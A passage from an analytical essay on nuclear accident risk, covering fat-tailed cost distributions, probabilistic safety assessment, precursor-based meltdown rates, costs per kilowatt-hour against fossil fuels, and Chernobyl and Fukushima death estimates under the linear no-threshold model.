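| Hofert and Wüthrich | 19 above $150 million | 0.79 | 0.41 to 1.16 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 59 above $20 million, since 1980 | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
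| Wheatley and colleagues | 23 above $800 million, whole period | 0.87 | 0.56 to 1.18 |

An α of 1 or more lies well outside the range when the small losses are included. When only the large losses are used, it lies inside the range, so the mean could be finite. Confidence in an infinite mean therefore comes from dozens of modest accidents, and it is justified only if the same law governs both modest accidents and disasters. The evidence for dragon kings is weak, but it suggests that disasters follow a different law, in which case the largest losses would be even bigger than the current one predicts.

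A newer analysis by Klar uses a different method and supports an infinite mean. For every pair of losses above a threshold, he divided their difference by their sum. For a Pareto distribution, the average of this ratio is the same at every threshold. It is about 0.39 when α is 1 and higher when the tail is fatter. For the 125 nuclear events that cost more than $10 million, the average was between 0.45 and 0.63, which corresponds to an α between 0.78 and 0.40.

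The ratio did not stabilize as the threshold rose. The implied α was 0.49 for the 64 largest losses, 0.76 for the 31 largest and 0.57 for the 13 largest. Klar considers an α of about 0.65 possible and an infinite mean "very likely". But he used the dataset of 216 events, so his result checks the statistics but not the cost figures.

Klar's analysis of wildfires in Alberta is a reason for caution, because the estimate of α depended on which fires were included. Among 571 fires that cost at least 25,000 Canadian dollars to fight, α was 0.85, which implies an infinite mean. Among the 142 that cost at least 150,000 dollars, α was 1.17, and it stayed close to that at higher thresholds. Klar concluded that the mean was probably finite. His nuclear sample has only 125 events, fewer than the smaller group of fires, so a similar change in α among the largest nuclear losses would be very hard to detect.

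### The lognormal alternative

A simple Pareto distribution fits badly when the losses from before and after 1980 are combined. On logarithmic axes, the curve bends downward at about $800 million. In an appendix to the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues tried a lognormal and a two-part Pareto on the 100 losses above $20 million. The two-part Pareto had an α of 0.27 below the bend and 0.87 above it. The data were about 150 times as likely under the lognormal as under the simple Pareto, but only about twice as likely under the two-part Pareto as under the lognormal.

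A lognormal always has a finite mean, even without a ceiling on losses, and with the fitted parameters that mean is about $2.4 billion per event. Under the lognormal, a loss as large as Fukushima's would happen about once in 600 events, compared with once in 143 under the Pareto with an α of 0.55. But the lognormal mean is also very uncertain. Raising the spread parameter by one standard error, with the other parameter unchanged, would increase it almost fivefold.

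Wheatley and colleagues reply that the combined data mix two different periods, so no single distribution should be expected to fit them. For the events since 1980, the estimated α stays between 0.5 and 0.6 whether the threshold is $20 million or $1 billion, as it would for a true Pareto distribution. This is a good reply, but in the preprint they fitted only Pareto distributions to the later period. Only a handful of losses remain at a threshold of about $1 billion, and data from a lognormal distribution with a large spread could easily give a stable estimate of α over the same range.

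Even under a lognormal with the fitted spread, the worst few events account for most of the total cost. The record therefore shows a fat tail under either model, and the disagreement is about whether the mean is infinite.

### Errors in the costs

The largest costs changed a great deal between versions of the dataset. The recorded cost of Chernobyl rose from $32 billion in the preprint to $259 billion in the list published with the University of Sussex article *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016). Three Mile Island went from $2.8 billion to $11 billion. Five events from the 1950s that were in the preprint's top fifteen by cost are missing from the later top fifteen, including those at Kyshtym and Rocky Flats, which both served nuclear weapons programmes.

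The cost of an accident includes $6 million for each death, so the dollar figures depend on the long-disputed number of radiation deaths. Attributing 60,000 deaths to Chernobyl instead of 4,000 would add $336 billion to its cost.

These revisions change the exponent much less than the totals. Raising Chernobyl's cost from $32 billion to $259 billion would lower the preprint's α only from 0.55 to about 0.54, but it would more than double the total cost of the events since 1980. The preprint also estimated a 50% chance of another loss as large as Chernobyl's within 27 years. With the revised cost, that period would be about 62 years under the same model.

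The data may also omit some accidents, because the researchers relied on published sources in English. From 1980 to 2014, North America had about three times as many recorded events per reactor as Western Europe. In Hofert and Wüthrich's data, all the reported Asian accidents came from India or Japan. These differences could reflect safety, reporting or both.

If small accidents are more likely to go unreported, the tail will look fatter than it is. The preprint shows this effect below $20 million, where the estimated α drops. Above that level the effect is probably too small to matter. Even if the dataset has missed half of all losses between $20 million and $150 million since 1980, adding them would raise α from 0.55 to about 0.70, which still implies an infinite mean.

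Newer databases have better sources. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) covers about 900 events, more than 90% of them from official sources, and records safety and cost separately. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* expanded the collection to 1,250 events. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) uses accident precursors to estimate risk.

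### Old reactors and mixed sites

Some nuclear experts say that past accidents can't predict future ones because the industry changes its plants after each disaster. Three Mile Island prompted full-scale control room simulators and new emergency procedures. Fukushima led designers to favour reactors that can cool themselves for long periods without mains power.

Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem when they price risk, because their customers also learn from accidents, yet stable statistical patterns remain. The nuclear record partly supports both sides. Accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, which shows that the industry learned, but Fukushima still happened 25 years later.

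The estimates apply to a fleet like the one in 2014, which consisted mainly of second-generation reactors. Wheatley and colleagues left out newer designs such as the European Pressurised Reactor because they had too little operating experience, and made no allowance for reforms after Fukushima. Building new reactors does not remove the risk from older plants that keep running, but the results are weak evidence about a country that plans to build only new reactors.

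Finding out whether the reforms worked will take a long time. Under the preprint's models, the chance of going 12 years without another loss as large as Fukushima's is between about 85% and 94%. Such a quiet period would therefore be likely even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

The dataset also combines reactors with other nuclear sites. Four of the fifteen costliest events in the 2016 list happened at Sellafield in England, which has housed reactors, reprocessing plants and waste stores. Including such sites makes sense when judging the whole industry, but someone deciding whether to keep a particular reactor open needs a narrower figure. Including them probably affects the estimated frequency of accidents more than the extreme tail. All four Sellafield events happened before 1980, and the three largest losses since then were at reactors.

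Accidents at one site can also share a cause. Rose and Sweeting discuss whether such accidents are statistically independent in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to three meltdowns, which Wheatley and colleagues count as one event. Counting them separately would make accidents look more frequent and each one less costly, without changing the total loss.

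### Setting the losses against deaths from fossil fuels

According to Hakner, the researchers stress that their work does not quantify the risks of other energy sources. Sornette adds that other considerations may make nuclear power attractive in the future.

With one event a year and the reactors' average output of about 1,700 TWh a year, the mean losses for an α of 0.55 are roughly 0.08 US cents per kilowatt-hour if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, 0.2 cents if the worst is 10 times as costly, and 0.7 cents if it is 100 times as costly.

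At the same $6 million per death, coal's published rate of 24.6 deaths per TWh comes to about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and gas's rate of 2.8 comes to about 1.7 cents. This comparison favours fossil fuels, because the nuclear losses include property, clean-up and evacuation while the fossil fuel figures include only deaths.

Nuclear accidents would have to cost an average of about $29 billion a year to match the cost of the deaths from gas. With an α of 0.55, that would require a worst case about 800 times as costly as Fukushima, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. With the dragon-king model, a worst case about 170 times as costly as Fukushima, or roughly $29 trillion, would be enough. That is within the range Wheatley and colleagues suggest for the loss of a major city, so on their most pessimistic assumptions nuclear power could do about as much harm as gas, though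 still far less than coal.

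## What engineering models and near misses say about large nuclear accidents

Large nuclear accidents are too rare for a count of them to give a precise frequency. Engineers can instead estimate the frequency from equipment failures, such as those of pumps, valves and cables, and from human errors, which all happen often enough to count. For light water reactors, the most common type, this method, called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), typically gives between 1 core meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years and 1 in 100,000. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

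### How a probabilistic safety assessment works

An assessment starts with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of power from the grid, and an estimate of how often each one happens. Engineers then draw an event tree for each event, with a fork wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path to get the frequency of that path. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in a damaged core.

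The probabilities at the forks come from fault trees. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system, such as emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power before the core melts. If the generators fail independently, the meltdown frequency is

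1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000 per year

But a single maintenance mistake could disable both generators. If 1 generator failure in 20 has a shared cause like this, meltdowns become more than three times as frequent, at about 1 in 150,000 per year. A flood could cut the grid connection and disable both generators at once. If a flood like that came once in 10,000 years and nobody could restore power in time, it would cause about 15 times as many meltdowns as ordinary power failures.

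Real assessments are much larger. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees, about 22,000 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, 2018).

Estimating core damage is the first of three levels of analysis. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes from the reactor building. In the models, large early releases are typically about a tenth as frequent as core damage, because the containment building usually holds. Level 3 estimates the harm to the public and the environment, which depends on the weather, the number of people nearby and how they respond. Most countries require the first two levels, but level 3 studies are rare, even though a death rate can't be calculated without one.

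Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, cites a 1995 European study that assumed 5 core meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years. In 80% of them, the containment would hold and the accident would cost €431 million. In the other 20%, radiation would escape and the accident would cost about €83 billion. The average cost is about €17 billion per meltdown, of which contained accidents contribute only 2%.

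### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission commissioned the first large assessment, the Reactor Safety Study, to reassure the public. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which discusses a history of the method, the work took 60 person-years. The study estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980.

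The commission also circulated a summary that compared the chance of dying in a nuclear accident to the chance of being hit by a meteorite. Lévêque calls the summary misleading. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation, rejected it in 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident happened the same year. American reactors had run for only about 860 reactor-years by the end of the 1970s, so at the study's rate the chance of a meltdown by then was about 4%. The study was better at identifying what could go wrong. It found that small coolant leaks and operators' actions mattered much more than engineers had assumed. Both played a part at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open.

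Many specialists still think PSA is better at finding a plant's weak points than at estimating its total risk. At the Beznau plant in Switzerland, for example, the owners spent about half a billion dollars on bunkered safety systems, and the calculated core damage frequency fell sharply. That drop is useful to know about even if both estimates are too low.

### Counting core meltdowns

Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This gives a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from 1 to 10. By January 2026 the world total had reached 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. With no further meltdowns, the rate has fallen to 2.4 per 10,000.

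Other researchers count differently. Rose and Sweeting treat Fukushima as one accident, because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns, but they add a 1967 accident at a power reactor in Scotland. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events, several of them at experimental reactors. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, has the lowest count. Its *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents, leaving out Three Mile Island, where little radiation escaped.

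| What is counted | Number | Rate over 20,551 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents, World Nuclear Association | 2 | 1 in 10,300 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Core melt accidents, Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Damaged cores, Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Core damage events, Visualizing Energy | 10 | 1 in 2,100 |

The count of ten is the least relevant to a modern power plant. In the paper on their events database, Wheatley and colleagues exclude experimental reactors, which are small, and accidents that melted less than 1% of the core. In a 1980 accident at Saint-Laurent in France, for instance, fuel melted in one of more than a thousand channels.

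The result of testing the models depends on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. At 1 meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, the upper end of the usual PSA range, we would expect about two by now. If Fukushima counts as one, the total is three, which is no surprise because the chance of three or more is 34%. If it counts as three, the total is five, and the chance of five or more is only 6%. One is the better count for this test because the calculation assumes that meltdowns are independent, and the three at Fukushima plainly weren't.

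The lower end of the PSA range fits the record badly, whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. At 1 meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 1 in 800. However, the record combines seventy years of very different reactors, including Chernobyl, which was not a light water reactor and so was never covered by the usual PSA figures.

The models are less accurate for releases of radiation. Sornette and colleagues point out that even the highest typical estimate, 1 large release per 100,000 reactor-years, implies far fewer releases than have happened. At that rate, the expected number by now would be 0.2, but there have been two, counting Fukushima once. The chance of two or more would be about 2%. Chernobyl had no containment structure, which explains part of the mismatch. Fukushima's reactors did have containment, but the assessments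 usually covered one reactor at a time and left out the rest of the site and disasters affecting the whole region.

### Why large losses were more common than predicted

Three accidents are too few for a strong test, so Sornette and colleagues also included smaller losses. They compared 99 recorded nuclear events with a curve of predicted losses based on the Reactor Safety Study. Losses above $1 billion had happened about 100 times as often as predicted.

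The comparison is rough because the curve dates from the 1970s and the recorded events include accidents at other nuclear facilities and the cost of lost production. Sornette and colleagues warn that the database is not reliable enough to base policy on. But a hundredfold gap is large, and their cascade model could explain it.

In that model, α is |ln β| / ln Λ, where β is the chance that an accident goes on to another stage and Λ is the factor by which each stage multiplies the damage. Sornette and colleagues fitted the model to both curves. For the predicted losses, they found β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, so α is about 2.2. For the recorded losses, they found β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, so α is about 0.54, a little below the 0.7 they found by fitting a power law directly. The next table shows how likely an accident is to grow to a given multiple of its initial damage, including when only β or only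 Λ changes.

| β | Λ | α | More than 100 times | More than 1,000 times | More than 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 610,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 650 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 39 |

Changing both values makes the mean infinite, while changing either alone leaves α just above 1, where the mean is still finite. Sornette and colleagues understate these changes by describing each as an error of just 5%. Raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the chance that an accident stops at any given stage, from 10% to 5%, and raising Λ from 1.05 to 1.10 doubles the growth in damage per stage. Overestimating every safety barrier's chance of stopping an accident by a factor of two would be a serious mistake, but an easy one to make when the barriers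 have rarely been tested in a real accident.

The model is also much simpler than a reactor, because β and Λ are the same at every stage. A strong containment building might stop most accidents at one point, which would bend the curve. So although the model shows how a modest-looking error could produce the observed gap, it can't show that it did.

Sornette and colleagues also found that the rate of events fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, while the shape of the loss distribution stayed the same. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but no better at stopping them from growing. The later, larger dataset of Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suggests that the tail of the distribution became fatter after Three Mile Island.

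### Estimating the meltdown rate from near misses

Each of the three major accidents had a forerunner. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one would at Three Mile Island two years later. Fuel failed in a reactor at Leningrad in 1975, eleven years before Chernobyl. In 1999, twelve years before Fukushima, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and knocked out some of its power supplies. Near misses like these, called precursors, are far more common than meltdowns, so analysts can use them to tell much sooner whether reactors are getting safer.

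The NRC's page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how it scores near misses. For an event such as a power failure, analysts calculate the probability that the core would have melted, given what had already gone wrong. For a broken safety system, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of a meltdown while it lasted. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

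Adding up the scores gives the number of meltdowns that the near misses would have produced on average:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of the precursors' probabilities / reactor-years

Suppose a fleet has 200 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a meltdown, and one more with a 1 in 20 chance. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.052, or about 1 per 19,000 reactor-years. The worst precursor accounts for 96% of that total, so the severity of near misses can also be fat-tailed.

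Wheatley and colleagues used this method to estimate core damage frequencies for four regions. The third column of the table excludes the meltdowns. For Japan, it also excludes the near misses at Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant that the same tsunami flooded. Daini kept one external power line, and its operators avoided a meltdown.

| Region | Reactor-years | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, from other near misses | With the major accidents and Daini |
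|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| United States, since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.8 | 9.1 |

Multiplying the third column by the reactor-years, and counting the United States only once, gives an expected total of about 3.2 meltdowns. This is close to the actual count of three major accidents, even though the calculation leaves them out. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the estimates outside the United States come from a rough conversion of ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale.

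Wheatley and colleagues also found that core damage frequency at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to new equipment and lessons from the accident. An earlier estimate for 1969 to 1979 was 23 per 10,000 reactor-years. The average since 1980 is about 40 times lower, so a hundredfold fall would mean that recent years have been better than that average. Wheatley and colleagues consider PSA estimates below 1 in 10,000 credible for American plants today, and perhaps 1 in 100,000 for plants with excellent safety systems and little exposure to natural hazards.

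The best answer to the claim that engineers have always underestimated the risk of nuclear accidents is that the worldwide average of 1 accident per 6,900 reactor-years includes the 1970s, when American reactors were much more dangerous. Applying that average to American reactors now would be a mistake.

Precursor studies take the number of near misses from experience, but they rely on probabilistic safety assessment models to estimate the probability that each one would have led to a meltdown. About 30% of the notable American precursors from 2000 to 2010 did not appear in the NRC's models beforehand, so the models' lists of possible accidents were far from complete. A disaster that overwhelms a plant in one step may occur without any earlier near misses.

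Progress has been slower recently. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors at American plants from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. But the total risk from precursors showed no significant trend over the decade, and two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of that risk. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total on record.

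### What accidents add to the cost of electricity

Wheatley and colleagues turned their estimates into a cost per kilowatt-hour. They assumed 1 core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a mean cost of $100 billion, and a reactor that produces 10 TWh a year:

(1/10,000 × $100 billion) / 10 billion kWh = $0.001, or 0.1 cents per kWh

By their comparison, this is similar to the accident and pollution costs of renewables and several times lower than those of fossil fuels. Lévêque reaches about the same figure in euros, but he assumes a frequency ten times lower (1 in 100,000) and a cost about ten times higher (€1 trillion), so the agreement is weak confirmation.

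Past accidents have cost more than 0.1 cents per kWh. In the events database, the full cost is $213 billion to $356 billion for Chernobyl, $244 billion to $415 billion for Fukushima and $110 billion to $225 billion for Three Mile Island. These figures include replacement electricity and the safety upgrades that other plants had to make. Dividing the total by the 96,876 TWh that reactors produced from 1965 to 2021 gives 0.6 to 1.0 cents per kWh. Most of the Three Mile Island money was spent on upgrades that made other reactors safer, and leaving those out would lower the result to between 0.5 and 0.8 cents.

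All three assumptions behind the 0.1-cent estimate contribute to the gap. Accidents have been about 1.6 times as frequent as assumed and have cost two to three times as much, and the average reactor has produced only about half as much electricity. The lower assumed frequency is reasonable for a Western reactor today. The assumed mean cost is harder to defend, because Wheatley and colleagues describe the risk as heavy-tailed but still use a single average.

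The next table tests that average. It assumes every core damage accident costs at least $10 billion, roughly what Three Mile Island cost excluding upgrades at other plants, and that larger costs follow a Pareto distribution with the α of 0.55 from the studies of nuclear losses. The frequency and output are the same as in the original calculation.

| Largest possible cost | Mean cost per accident | Cost per kWh |
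|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | 0.09 cents |
| $10 trillion | $267 billion | 0.27 cents |
| $100 trillion | $764 billion | 0.76 cents |
| No limit | infinite | infinite |

The figure of $100 billion is therefore about right if the worst accident costs $1 trillion, but some worst-case estimates are higher. Lévêque cites a German study whose most expensive scenario costs €5.6 trillion, with wind and light rain contaminating an area where millions of people live. Astral Codex Ten suggests $10 trillion for an accident that forced the evacuation of Tokyo. A ceiling of $10 trillion would nearly triple the original estimate.

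Even so, 0.27 cents per kWh is far below the cost of deaths from gas (1.7 cents) and coal (15 cents), valuing each death at $6 million. Using the historical accident rate and the output of an average reactor today, about 6.4 TWh a year, would multiply the figures in the table by 2.3. Nuclear power would then match gas only if the worst accident could cost about $100 trillion, which is close to the annual output of the world economy. Nuclear power therefore ranks better than fossil fuels even with a very fat tail, but the claim that its accidents cost about as little as those of renewables depends on the maximum cost assumed for an accident.

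### Causes outside the plant and new reactors

Sornette and Ayoub combined a large database of precursors with simplified probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) models, and traced 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant. They also found that the severity of precursors follows a Pareto distribution, with a separate group of "dragon kings", outliers too extreme to fit that distribution, at the top.

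In the American data, two precursors dominated the total risk, and both began when the plant lost its outside power supply. Natural phenomena caused only 5 of the 74 precursors in Hunter's report, but that count gives a small fault the same weight as a near disaster.

If the 95% is even roughly right, an assessment that covers only internal faults misses nearly all of the risk. Lévêque cites the French utility EDF, which estimated 5 core meltdowns per million reactor-years for one of its designs without considering earthquakes or floods. If internal faults were only 5% of the risk, the full figure would be 20 times as high, or 1 per 10,000 reactor-years.

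Engineers expect new reactors to be much safer. International guidelines set a limit of 1 core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years for new plants, compared with 1 in 10,000 for old ones, and the estimate for the European Pressurised Reactor in Finland is 1 in 500,000. If all of the world's 415 operating reactors were that safe, there would be a core damage accident about once every 1,200 years.

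Sornette and Ayoub are less optimistic. They calculate that new designs focused on external causes could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years for the world's reactors. With 415 reactors, that is 1 per 125,000 reactor-years, a rate four times the Finnish estimate for core damage of any size. The improvement would be fairly modest, since the earlier estimate was a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years, or one every 87 to 216 years on average.

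It will take a very long time to learn from experience which estimate is closer. A fleet of 415 reactors would have to run for about 3,600 years without a meltdown to show with 95% confidence that meltdowns are as rare as 1 in 500,000 reactor-years.

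## How many people a nuclear accident could kill, and whether that would change the ranking

The studies that found an infinite mean for nuclear accidents measured losses in dollars, while deaths per terawatt-hour measures only deaths. Deaths can be a small part of the dollar loss. At $6 million per death, Fukushima's one known radiation death and 2,313 evacuation deaths make up about 8% of its $166 billion cost.

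A fat tail in costs implies a fat tail in deaths only if deaths rise with costs. If deaths are proportional to cost raised to the power k, and costs have a tail exponent of α, then deaths have a tail exponent of α/k. The α found for nuclear losses is 0.55, so mean deaths are infinite if k is 1 but finite if k is ½, because α/k is then 1.1, which is greater than 1.

The accident record contains too little data to estimate k. Three Mile Island cost $11 billion in the later dataset and killed nobody directly, while Fukushima cost about two-thirds as much as Chernobyl but killed far fewer people with radiation. To judge how many people an accident could kill, we have to look at how much radioactive material can escape and what it does to people.

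### What the Chernobyl estimates count

Our World in Data counts 64 deaths from Chernobyl as confirmed, including 15 from thyroid cancer by 2005. The higher estimates differ largely because they cover different groups of people. R. Scott Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT, compared them in a 2025 lecture. The last column of the table shows the nuclear death rate that each estimate would imply for 1965 to 2021, after adding 2,314 deaths from Fukushima.

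| Chernobyl deaths | What the estimate covers | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Confirmed deaths | 0.02 |
| 433 | Our World in Data's figure, with expected thyroid cancer deaths | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | The most exposed people in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia | 0.07 |
| 9,000 | A wider population in the same three countries | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | Europe, up to 2065 | 0.19 |
| 40,000 | Europe, from independent British scientists | 0.44 |
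| 60,000 | The world, from independent British scientists | 0.64 |
| 270,000 | Greenpeace's estimate | 2.8 |

The figures of 4,000 and 60,000 don't necessarily contradict each other, since the lower one leaves out nearly everyone the higher one includes. But all the estimates of 4,000 or more consist mainly of cancer deaths calculated with the linear no-threshold model.

### How the model turns doses into deaths

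The model multiplies three numbers:

deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

Radiation dose is measured in sieverts, which adjust the energy that radiation deposits in the body for the biological damage it does. Kemp takes the cancer risk from a report by the US National Academies, which estimated that if 100,000 people each received 0.1 sieverts, about 610 would die from solid cancers as a result, or 0.061 deaths per sievert.

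Because the relationship between dose and deaths is a straight line through zero, 10 millisieverts (mSv) each for 1,000 people should kill as many as 1 mSv each for 10,000 people. Researchers can therefore add up everyone's doses to get a total in person-sieverts. A toll of 60,000 corresponds to about 1 million person-sieverts, or 1.3 mSv for each of Europe's roughly 750 million people. One of Kemp's students noted that natural background radiation in Europe varies by country from about 1.5 to 5.8 mSv a year. The model can therefore predict 60,000 deaths from an average dose smaller than one year of natural radiation.

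Nobody could detect 60,000 extra cancer deaths among Europeans in cancer statistics. About a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers. If the same is true of Europeans, 150 million of those now alive will die of these cancers anyway, and another 60,000 deaths would raise that number by 0.04%.

### The evidence at low doses

Among survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, chance variation and small biases hide any effect. The main problem is sample size. Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size, one of which received an extra dose, and want the expected difference in cancer deaths to be twice its standard error. At the risk above, each group would need about 34,000 people for a dose of 100 mSv, 3.4 million for 10 mSv and 340 million for 1 mSv. Even in groups that large, a slight difference in smoking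 rates could outweigh the effect of the radiation.

Since the statistics can't settle the question, both sides rely partly on biology. Kemp argues that a single photon can break both strands of a DNA molecule, and that cells sometimes repair such breaks badly, which can lead to cancer. If so, no dose is too small to carry some risk. Critics of the model respond that cells repair most damage and may adapt to low doses. That is a good reason to think the risk per sievert is lower at low doses, and researchers often reduce the slope of the line to allow for it. Halving the slope would halve the toll, but the toll would be zero only if the body's defences worked perfectly below some dose.

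Our World in Data gives two reasons to doubt the high tolls. Cancer rates in Ukraine were not higher closer to Chernobyl, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, in reports from 2008 and 2018, did not expect health effects in the general population. The cancer rates are fairly weak evidence, because the model predicts an increase too small to notice in most places. The predicted effect of natural radiation would also be hard to detect. According to the model, someone who spent 70 years at 5.8 mSv a year instead of 1.5 would have a risk of fatal cancer about 1.8 percentage points higher. Differences in smoking, diet and medical care between countries could easily hide that.

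A 2020 review cited by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concluded that any threshold could be no higher than 10 mSv. This strongly supports counting deaths among people who received large doses. It gives much weaker support to the continent-wide estimates, because a threshold of 5 or 10 mSv would fit the evidence and could remove most of the 60,000 deaths.

### The American review of the model

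In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and a rule derived from it that requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". At a public NRC meeting that July, some scientists called the model inappropriate for low doses, while others argued that recent research supports it, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Energy Department dropped the rule in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

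In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the rule too, but to keep the linear model as a basis for its standards and leave the general dose limits for workers and the public unchanged. It found no agreed alternative to the model and no scientific consensus on a threshold. In 2021 it had rejected petitions arguing that low doses are good for people. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the NRC expected to finalize the change within months, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

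The NRC was under presidential orders to reconsider the model and would probably have welcomed a good replacement, so its decision to keep it suggests that the critics don't have one yet. But the NRC also accepts that the margin of error at very low doses includes zero harm. Its proposal would change how hard operators must work to reduce exposure, and it wouldn't affect the accuracy of any estimate of Chernobyl's death toll.

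### Deaths from the evacuation of Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the authorities widened the evacuation zone from 3 km to 10 km and then 20 km, and people outside it left voluntarily. Many spent months in crowded gyms and public buildings. Some had been moved out of care homes, and others lost access to their usual medical treatment.

A year after the accident, the Japanese government attributed 573 deaths to the stress of evacuation. By September 2020 the count had reached 2,313. It may have risen since, but another 100 deaths would add only 0.001 deaths per TWh to the nuclear rate.

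The 2,313 deaths among about 160,000 evacuees amount to a risk of about 1.4% per person. In the linear model, a dose of roughly 240 mSv would carry the same risk of fatal cancer, so the evacuation saved lives overall only if it spared the average evacuee more than that. The comparison is rough because the earthquake and tsunami contributed to some of the deaths, and a fatal cancer decades later usually shortens a life by less than a death soon after the accident. But elderly hospital patients may not live long enough to develop a cancer, so moving them in a hurry can easily do more harm than good.

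Nobody knows how many people would have died without an evacuation. Moving fewer people or providing better care, for instance, would probably have prevented some of the 2,313 deaths. The death toll of a future accident will depend on similar decisions as well as on the reactor.

### What limits the toll

A reactor can't release more radioactive material than it contains, and usually most of it stays inside. Chernobyl released about 85 petabecquerels of caesium-137, the isotope responsible for much of the long-term dose. A petabecquerel is a thousand trillion radioactive decays per second. Fires helped carry the material into the air, and the reactor had no containment to stop it. Fukushima's three damaged reactors released a total of about 21 petabecquerels, which is about a twelfth as much per reactor as Chernobyl.

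The weather determines where the radioactive material from an accident goes. At Fukushima, the wind blew most of the plume over the Pacific, which Kemp calls lucky. If the wind had carried it towards Tokyo, the same release would have produced a much larger collective dose, and so a higher death toll in the linear model, because more people live under that path.

Protective measures can also prevent many deaths. In the days after Chernobyl, children drank milk contaminated with iodine-131, which decays within months. The Soviet authorities took at least three days to admit the accident. Immediately telling people to avoid the milk could have prevented many of the roughly 4,800 thyroid cancers that the UN committee's findings imply. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so protecting people from it may mean keeping them off the land for much longer.

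Engineering studies combine these factors. The largest toll among the studies that Sornette and colleagues cite is about 100,000 later cancer deaths, with a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year or less. They attribute the high number to the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. An average reactor produces about 6.4 TWh a year, so an accident like that would add

100,000 / 100 million / 6.4 = 0.00016 deaths per TWh

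That is about half a percent of the published nuclear rate. The estimated frequency could be far too low, since losses above $1 billion have been about 100 times as common as predicted. A hundredfold correction would still add only 0.016 deaths per TWh. For the accident alone to match gas, it would have to happen about 18,000 times as often as modeled.

### An estimate that puts nuclear power close to gas

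Kemp reaches a much higher death rate by starting from past accidents. In his estimate, a typical major accident releases 18 petabecquerels of caesium-137, about a fifth as much as Chernobyl did. He gives Chernobyl little weight because only 11 reactors of its type still operate.

He assumes that the fallout would initially give the average European 18 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) a year from the ground. The dose rate then halves every 30.2 years. Multiplying by 220/150 adds the radiation that people breathe in or eat:

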